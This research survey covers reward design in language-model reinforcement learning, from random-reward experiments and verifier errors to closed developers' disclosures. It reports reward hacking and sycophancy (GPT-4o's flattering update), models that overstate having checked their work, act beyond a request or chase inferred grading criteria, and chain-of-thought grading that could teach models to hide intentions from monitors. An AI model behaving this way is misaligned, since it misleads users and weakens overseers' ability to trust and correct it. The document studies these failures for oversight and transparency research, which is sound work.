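Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and describe the reason random rewards can improve models as unresolved between two explanations. One, from *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is that clipping has too small an effect to matter and that strong models gain because random rewards reinforce few wrong answers when most answers are right. The other is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested for contamination by showing models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for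 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* counters that none of its training datasets appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math. That is a weak reply, since the model may have seen the test questions elsewhere. Alibaba has not released the pretraining data, so outsiders can't determine whether it did.

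### The same test with known pretraining data

OLMo lets researchers test more thoroughly whether the reward caused the change. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, applied random rewards to checkpoints that the Allen Institute for AI saved while pretraining OLMo 2 7B. They tested the resulting models on newly generated problems in the style of GSM8K, which the models could not have memorized.

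One experiment compared a checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining with one from just after the start of mid-training, the last and more mathematical part of pretraining. Each checkpoint generated a set of answers, and the team assigned those answers random rewards. The team then trained each checkpoint on each set, with 16 runs per combination. Scores are percentages, and gains are in percentage points.

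| Checkpoint that wrote the answers | Checkpoint trained on them | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The two checkpoints in each pair learned from identical answers and rewards, so the difference in their gains must come from the checkpoints themselves. This counts against any explanation based only on how many right answers happened to earn a reward.

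The average gains can depend heavily on one lucky run. The run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, which accounts for about 4.2 of the 4.5 points in that row's average. The other fifteen runs averaged gains of about 0.4 points. The bottom row depends less on its best run, as the other fifteen still gained nearly 12 points on average. Mao and colleagues define a model's "reachability" through its expected performance after training, but their headline figures are mostly for the best run, which makes the results look better.

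Another experiment replaced the questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem, scores in some runs rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, even though training included no actual problems. When the instruction was removed too, all 32 runs stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Evidently, the instruction drew out something the model had already learned, and training sometimes reinforced it by chance.

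These results fit the pretraining-habits explanation better than the contamination one, at least for OLMo 2. The model had not seen these particular problems, but it had practiced problems of the same type in the GSM8K material in its mid-training data. The spread between runs may also explain why Shao and colleagues found no gain in OLMo 2. If only a few runs produce large gains, a single run will usually show little or no gain. The two teams also used different tests, so this is only one possible explanation.

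Mao and colleagues also took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and trained them with a reward for correct answers. Two checkpoints that both solved 3.5% of the problems at first reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs. The reward and the starting scores were the same, so no one could have predicted from them which checkpoint would improve more.

To check for contamination in Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between the RL-Zero training problems, the evaluation sets and the pretraining data, then trained the base model with random rewards. Scores stayed flat or fell on every benchmark, which they take as evidence that the decontamination worked. The result supports that conclusion, but the control was not very sensitive. RL-Zero's main mathematics tests are AIME 2024 and 2025, and on the 2025 test even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from random rewards. If random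 rewards raise scores as rarely as they did in some of the OLMo 2 experiments, it would take several flat runs to rule out an effect.

Another RL-Zero experiment changed the pretraining data instead of the reward. The team ran the same reinforcement learning on two early versions of the base model, one of which had too few examples of reasoning in its mid-training data. That version's answers did not get longer during training, and it did not learn to backtrack or check its work. This result is the reverse of the random-reward control, and it shows that a real reward can fail to produce the expected behavior when the base model hasn't been trained on enough reasoning.

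### How accurate a reward has to be

If random rewards can help, developers might conclude that a reward's accuracy hardly matters. Three teams have tested how much accuracy matters, and their main conclusions seem to conflict.

| Study | Models trained | Training data | Errors in the reward | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | 225 to 3,600 medical, legal or financial prompts | Ordinary mistakes of LLM judges | Cheap judges came within 1 to 3 points of the best on average |
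| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and five models for database queries | 12,769 mathematics problems, 600 query tasks | Wrong answer keys | 8.5 to 10 points lower on mathematics with every key wrong, 5–12% lower on queries |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5,000 hard mathematics problems | A checker that rejects right answers | Up to 10% higher pass rates after the fix |

A simple formula from the review by Gupta and Joshi helps in comparing them. Let $f_+$ be the share of wrong answers that earn the reward by mistake and $f_-$ the share of right answers that fail to earn it. If mistakes depend on nothing else, a right answer earns more than a wrong one on average by

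$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

A checker that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.8, so the learning signal shrinks by a fifth. Rewarding answers by coin flip gives $f_+ = f_- = 0.5$ and a $J$ of zero, so the reward should produce no learning. Any gain from random rewards must therefore come from the model or the algorithm.

Random reward errors mostly slow learning down. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a Qwen2.5-7B model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% under clean rewards. The formula is not reliable across models, though. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of the rewards reversed, even though $J$ was 0.4, twice its value in the Qwen experiment.

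Systematic mistakes can be much worse, because the model can learn to trigger them. When researchers built a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy on an arithmetic task ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than the error rate, and the three studies examine different kinds.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the "incorrect" answer keys that Shao and colleagues had used and found that 8 were correct. They removed all the correct keys they could find, 16.4% of the total, and repeated the experiment. On MATH-500, the model trained on the remaining keys scored 9.0 points below one trained on clean data, compared with 5.0 points below in the earlier experiment.

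Training on these wrong keys was destructive only when the models had several attempts per problem, where the trained model scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained one. On a single attempt, it still beat the untrained model and did about as well as a model rewarded only for format. The wrong keys were the model's own earlier mistakes, so it could match them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data. Training thus made the model more confident in its old errors. Using a random whole number as the key did far more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting scores. This differs from a coin-flip reward because an answer earns the point only if it matches an arbitrary number, which a careful solution almost never does.

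Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human annotators' errors. They corrected 372 of 600 tasks from a public dataset in which a model turns questions into database queries. Five models trained on the uncorrected version were 5–12% less accurate.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite error, in which a checker rejects right answers. Of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, two language models agreed that 38.5% were right, and a manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. Most of the wrong rejections came from differences in wording, formatting or notation. Early in training, the checker found no right answer to about half of the prompts, while the language models found none for only 35%. So on about one prompt in seven, the model being trained had solved the problem at least once but learned nothing from it.

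Xu and colleagues added a small language model that re-examines rejected answers. They measured a 10% gain on a benchmark they built from answers that are hard to verify, so this is probably close to the most the fix can achieve. Gupta and Joshi put the typical gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points, with 6% more time per training step, and note that Xu and colleagues do not report how often the small model accepts wrong answers.

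The claim of robustness comes from *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* by Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026). They trained models on requests with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge marks as met or unmet, and compared up to twelve judges. Three frontier models then graded the results. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight judge, came within 1.0 point of the best judge on average and cut the estimated grading cost by 98.8%.

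Their results show that the title is too broad. A weak judge left the smallest trained model well below its starting score. Two judges agreed with the frontier models about equally (0.76 on an index where 1 is perfect), but one was among the best for training and the other, Qwen3 8B, produced models that scored lower than untrained ones. Overall agreement, like the overall error rate, does not distinguish harmless mistakes from exploitable ones. The team also chose Gemma 4 26B after seeing the training results, so a developer who picked a judge in advance might do worse. Language models also graded the finished models, which is a weakness because the study of reasoning judges by Liu, Yu and colleagues found answers that fooled both the training judge and the stronger reference judge.

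Both findings can be true because the studies made different comparisons. Plesner and colleagues compared imperfect judges with one another, and none of their runs had an error-free reward. Zhu and Kang compared clean data with data containing a large amount of consistent error. At low error rates, the results are similar in size. Making 10% of the answer keys wrong caused an average loss of 1.5 points, which is within the 1-to-3-point gap between cheap judges and the best one. A developer could reasonably accept either loss, but neither study supports extending tolerance of a few scattered mistakes to an error that the model can find and repeat.

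All three teams trained only or mainly on Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used Qwen. Several central results also rest on a single run. Because Llama and Qwen responded so differently to random rewards, the error rates that Qwen tolerates are a poor guide to what a Llama or OLMo model would tolerate.

### Unrewarded habits in released checkpoints

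Released checkpoints also let outsiders see when a model picked up a habit that no reward targeted. Shao and colleagues measured how often OLMo 2 7B wrote code in its MATH-500 solutions before and after supervised finetuning. The rate rose from 0% to 98.0%. No reinforcement learning had taken place yet, so the example answers used in finetuning must have introduced the habit.

The habit of writing code was probably harmful for OLMo 2. Its solutions were right 21.0% of the time with code and 40.0% without it, although the second figure comes from only about ten answers. Shao and colleagues then trained the finetuned model with a stricter version of the format reward, given only to answers without Python. The model had got worse with the ordinary format reward, but it gained 8.9 points with the stricter one.

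The same approach would help with the safety losses in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The stage tables can't show whether the correctness reward caused the losses during RLVR or whether any further training would have weakened refusals. An outsider could run the RLVR stage twice from the public DPO checkpoint, once with the published reward and once with rewards assigned by coin flip. If safety fell equally in both runs, the content of the reward would not be the cause. A third run with only the KL penalty would be pointless, because the model starts at the reference and nothing would move it. The same two runs could test for changes in flattery, calibration or any other behavior that the reward doesn't measure. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such runs as a standard control.

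One pair of runs would not be enough. Suppose safety scores from identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. Detecting a true difference of 2 points four times out of five would take about 5 runs of each kind, and detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 17. A drop of about half a point, as in OLMo 2 7B and 13B, is too small for any affordable experiment of this type to detect. The much larger drop at 32B would be easy to test if training a model that size cost less.

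### What one-at-a-time ablations miss

Most ablations in these recipes remove or change one component and keep the rest. They measure the component's effect in one recipe, and its effect in another may differ in size or even direction. For example, an ablation of the stricter format reward alone would have shown that it harms OLMo 2, and a developer would have dropped it, although it was part of a combination that helped. Olmo 3's comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning showed a similar reversal on GPQA, where reinforcement learning helped only after DPO.

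The number of possible combinations doubles with each added component. With five components, testing every combination takes 32 configurations, while one-at-a-time ablation takes 6. At five runs each, that is 160 runs against 30. Developers are unlikely to pay for 160 runs at the scale of a finished model, and results from small models may not carry over.

Testing only pairs of components that have a known reason to interact takes less compute. Verifier errors and auxiliary rewards are one such pair. When every answer in a GRPO group gets the same accuracy reward, side rewards such as length decide the update, which is why *EFRame* (2025) uses plain right-or-wrong rewards where possible. A checker that rejects right answers creates more of these tied groups. Xu and colleagues used no side rewards, but if they had, the checker's errors would have let those rewards decide the update for roughly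 one prompt in seven early in training. An ablation of the length reward would therefore show a larger effect with a poor checker than with a good one, and the result would not carry over from one to the other. Running each checker with and without the length reward, four configurations in total, would measure this interaction directly.

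## What closed developers disclose about their rewards

An outsider needs the starting checkpoint and the original reward to rerun a training stage with a coin-flip reward. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish neither for their leading models. Each release comes with a system card or model card that consists mostly of test results, and the companies occasionally publish a longer account of something that went wrong.

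### What the system cards contain

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It covers the training method in one paragraph of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that reinforcement learning teaches the model to refine its thinking, try different strategies and recognize its mistakes. OpenAI described o3, a 2025 model, in nearly the same words. The paragraph doesn't explain how OpenAI scores an answer.

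Elsewhere in the Astra card, OpenAI writes that its training penalizes cheating and unauthorized actions, which amounts to an auxiliary reward of unknown size. It also reports improving its "grading during reinforcement learning" but doesn't describe the change. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests from users its systems flag as potentially high risk, so a tester with an ordinary account may never see that behavior.

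OpenAI publishes the exact length penalty for one of its tests, but its description of training gives no such figure for any reward. On HealthBench Professional, which grades medical answers, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, so readers can calculate how much length lowers the adjusted score.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the training method in one sentence, which refers to "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" toward the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's public statement of how the model should behave. The card also mentions workers who choose between answers, so human preferences play some part.

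Google DeepMind names more methods in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), which lists supervised finetuning and "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback". The critic is presumably a model that grades answers. Google DeepMind's later cards add little. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* refers readers to the earlier card for the training data, and *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) attributes that model's progress to unspecified "algorithmic improvements".

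The table below has the same columns as the earlier table of open releases.

| Release | Weights | Data | Reward models | Reward formulas and coefficients | Code | Checkpoints between stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | User ratings named as a new source | Not described | One added reward named, no weights | No | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | No | General description | Not described | A penalty for cheating, size not given | No | None |
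| Claude Opus 5 | No | General description, including preference data | Not described | None | No | None released, several tested internally |
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | Types of post-training data named | Human and "critic" feedback named | None | No | None |

Anthropic's card is most informative about the model's behavior during training. Anthropic used automated summaries to review about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase, across thousands of training environments. The clearest problem was that Opus 5 stated answers with more confidence than its reasoning supported. In one episode, it guessed the answer to a visual puzzle and then claimed to have checked how the diagonals met. In another, a user asked only for an explanation, but the model found a bug in its earlier work and fixed it without asking. Anthropic notes that this second episode earned no reward. Readers can't tell whether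 the unrequested fix was the reason, but few closed developers disclose the score of even a single training episode.

All three companies report that some behaviors got worse between versions, but none links the changes to a reward. Google compares Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro on five automated safety tests. It explains in a footnote that a positive change in tone is an improvement, which implies that a positive change on the other four means the model got worse. On that reading, text safety improved by 10.4 points, while image safety worsened by 3.1 and unjustified refusals by 3.7. Google reviewed the losses manually and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 makes slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8, although it is more accurate overall.

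OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The penalty for cheating might be the cause, since a penalty can teach a model to hide the signs of a behavior as well as to stop it. One of OpenAI's tests suggests that Astra isn't only hiding its cheating. When OpenAI planted forbidden targets beside very hard hacking problems, Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. The drop in attacks doesn't explain the change in the reasoning text, and OpenAI writes that it is still investigating.

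### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The fullest public account of a closed developer's reward blend came after OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it promised to refine its training techniques and system prompts. The blogger Willison (2025) had criticized that statement as "relatively thin", but in *2nd May 2025* he compared OpenAI's second statement to a good report on a service outage.

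In its second statement, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it trains on several reward signals and that their relative weights shape the model's behavior. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

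The account doesn't identify the primary signal or give the weight of either one. The weights can determine whether training pushes the model toward flattery. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 0.5 points from a flattering answer's score and the user ratings add 0.3. If both have a weight of 1, the answer loses 0.2 points overall. If the ratings have a weight of 2 instead, it gains 0.1.

OpenAI also writes that each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Small changes can add up to this result without any complicated interaction. If three changes each add 0.2 points to a flattering answer's score, their total of 0.6 outweighs a 0.5-point penalty, though no single change does.

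The account doesn't rule out that a single change caused most of the problem. Such a change could have passed because OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically tracked sycophancy. Testing this explanation would require retraining the update with each change removed in turn and measuring sycophancy each time. OpenAI published no such runs and no sycophancy score for the model before or after the update.

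The approval process had a related weakness. OpenAI had tested the model with a small number of users before release. Its usual measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward, so a model that had learned to earn good ratings would naturally do well. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response and released it.

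### Reasoning text that graders saw by mistake

Unlike DeepSeek, whose safety reward scored R1's reasoning, some closed developers try to avoid scoring the chain of thought so that models don't learn to censor it. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it was still not training on the chain of thought.

The practice failed in later models, which were accidentally trained against their chain of thought (CoT). *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, collects Anthropic's disclosures of these errors. OpenAI later found the same kind of error in its models, which Redwood discusses in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

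| Model | Reasoning text exposed to the reward | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Share not given | Unclear priorities within Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first error | Under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training | Technical error |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | About 8% of episodes | A second technical error |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of training attempts | A grader had access to the reasoning |

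Outsiders could not have anticipated OpenAI's error. In the post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of training pressure, partly because those models often wrote openly about misbehaving. OpenAI found the error only after it built a system to scan past training runs.

Redwood estimates that a few hours of checking would have caught Anthropic's larger error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance of including an affected one. For an error affecting 0.01% of episodes, the chance is only about 1%, so rare errors need an automatic test. Redwood suggests changing only the reasoning text in many episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

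OpenAI concluded that its error, which gave a grader access to the model's reasoning, probably did little damage. The access had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the company's measure of how well a monitor can read the model's intentions stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got a similar result, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

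Redwood Research mostly agreed, and its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern. The remaining concern is a small effect on rare text. Suppose the model mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the reward only there. That is 15 of every million attempts in the run, though the review prints a figure ten times larger. The model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal while the general measure of monitoring stayed the same. The reviewer put the chance of such suppression at perhaps 3%.

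Whether 15 in a million matters depends on the size of the run, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. The reviewer guesses that the run might have used ten trillion tokens. In that case, the attempts containing the rare text would total about 150 million tokens. For comparison, Tülu 3's experiment on adding reward-model scores used about 100,000 answers, or 40 million tokens if each answer had 400 tokens.

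Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less in their reasoning than OpenAI's do, mainly because rewards for the visible answer also change the reasoning, and only secondarily because of accidental grading of the reasoning itself. If he is right, keeping graders away from the chain of thought helps but doesn't guarantee informative reasoning.

### Transparency scores and legal duties

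Public measures of transparency provide little information about rewards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average company's score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This overstates the decline in disclosure because the researchers also changed the questions, made several of the 100 indicators harder to satisfy, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

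Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published its documents on Gemini 2.5 late. The article lists the industry's most opaque topics as training data, computing power, and the use and effects of the models, and does not include reward design.

The index covers post-training in its question about how developers obtain data. A company that trains on human preferences between model-written answers can satisfy two of that question's categories, human annotation and model-generated data, as Google's entry shows. The company gets credit for naming the source of its preference data, which Google already does in its cards. Readers would still not know what the annotators preferred, or how much weight their judgments had relative to a correctness check.

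EU law requires developers to disclose more, but mostly in private. Annex XI of the EU AI Act lists what developers of general-purpose models must document, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is designed to optimize for. On a natural reading this covers the rewards, although the annex doesn't mention coefficients or ablations. Developers must give the documents to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request, and confidentiality rules restrict what officials may pass on.

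Developers must also publish a separate summary of their training content. Anthropic's (2026) summary for Claude Opus 5 mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning". Google (2026) describes Gemini's post-training data in the same words as the Gemini 3 Pro model card, so its summary adds nothing about that data to what Google had already published.

### Reasons for withholding, and replies

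Anthropic asked another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the Opus 5 alignment assessment with internal discussions and report any serious omissions. In the instructions, which it published, Anthropic gave its reasons for limiting what it discloses. It doesn't want to reveal competitively sensitive information, draw attention to ways of misusing the model, or make claims it can't yet support.

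Competition gives developers a real reason to keep reward recipes secret, since a recipe can take many expensive runs to find and a rival could copy it in days. But DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Ai2 publish theirs, and a developer can release informative numbers without releasing the recipe. For OpenAI's error, Redwood Research suggests reporting the average difference between the scores of graders that see the reasoning and graders that don't, divided by the standard deviation of the reward. A similar ratio for GPT-4o's user ratings would have shown how much influence they had. Neither ratio would disclose the amount of training, which the reviewer considered the most important missing fact.

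The misuse argument applies to some details more than others. A list of the prompts that taught a model to refuse would help an attacker look for gaps, but knowing the weight on brevity or user ratings would not. Developers can show sensitive details to outside reviewers in confidence. When Redwood's reviewer asked for crucial information missing from OpenAI's draft, the company answered the most important questions in the post before publishing it. Some claims still depended on evidence OpenAI didn't share, and the reviewer wrote that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

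Publishing rewards might also make them easier to game, because later models learn from text that describes them. However, models already infer how a grader works. Anthropic's review of Opus 5's training found attempts to satisfy "the inferred grading criteria" instead of the requested task. Secrecy may slow this but doesn't prevent it, and outsiders who know a reward can look for ways that models might exploit it.

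### Internal knowledge and larger models

OpenAI and Anthropic may well know how much each of their rewards contributes, even though their training sections disclose little. Closed developers can compare checkpoints and repeat runs that outsiders never see. OpenAI tests many adjustments separately before combining them, and its second run of GPT-5.4 Instant was a direct ablation. Anthropic tests snapshots throughout post-training.

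Even with access to the full training signal, closed developers aren't always sure why a model's behavior changed. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 less often voiced suspicions of being tested than earlier models did, and that the cause of this change is unclear. OpenAI described its explanation of the GPT-4o problem as an early assessment.

It is also uncertain how far results from open models of 7 to 405 billion parameters apply to closed ones. The arithmetic of the training algorithm carries over best. If a developer uses GRPO and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as is standard, a language reward will decide the update whenever every answer is correct, whatever the model's size. But the cards don't name the algorithm, so outsiders can't tell whether this applies. Measured gains carry over less well, since DPO raised Tülu 3's MATH score at 8B and lowered it at 405B.

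The amount and variety of training may matter more than model size. Anthropic screened 15% of Opus 5's reinforcement learning transcripts. If those transcripts were the 1.5 million episodes it summarized, the total was about 10 million, compared with 100,000 answers in the Tülu 3 experiment. Opus 5 also trained in thousands of environments, while Nemotron 3 Super trained in 21, although Anthropic and Nvidia may count environments differently.

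A small influence on the reward could matter in a large training run and be undetectable in a small one. Redwood Research's reviewer assumes that the effect of a weak influence is proportional to its size. Over 10 million episodes, an influence one ten-thousandth as large as the reward's normal variation would then change the model as much as 1,000 episodes in which it was the whole reward. Over 100,000 episodes, the equivalent would be only 10. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption. If it holds, an open ablation that finds no effect from a minor reward is weak evidence about that reward's effect in a much longer run.

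The GPT-4o case matches one pattern from the open recipes. Models trained on a preference signal drift toward whatever the raters like, and OpenAI found that users sometimes favor agreeable answers. One match is weak evidence that such effects are the same size in closed models. A closed developer could provide better evidence by repeating a published experiment, such as Olmo 3's comparison of mixed and single-domain runs, on one of its own models and releasing only the differences in score.
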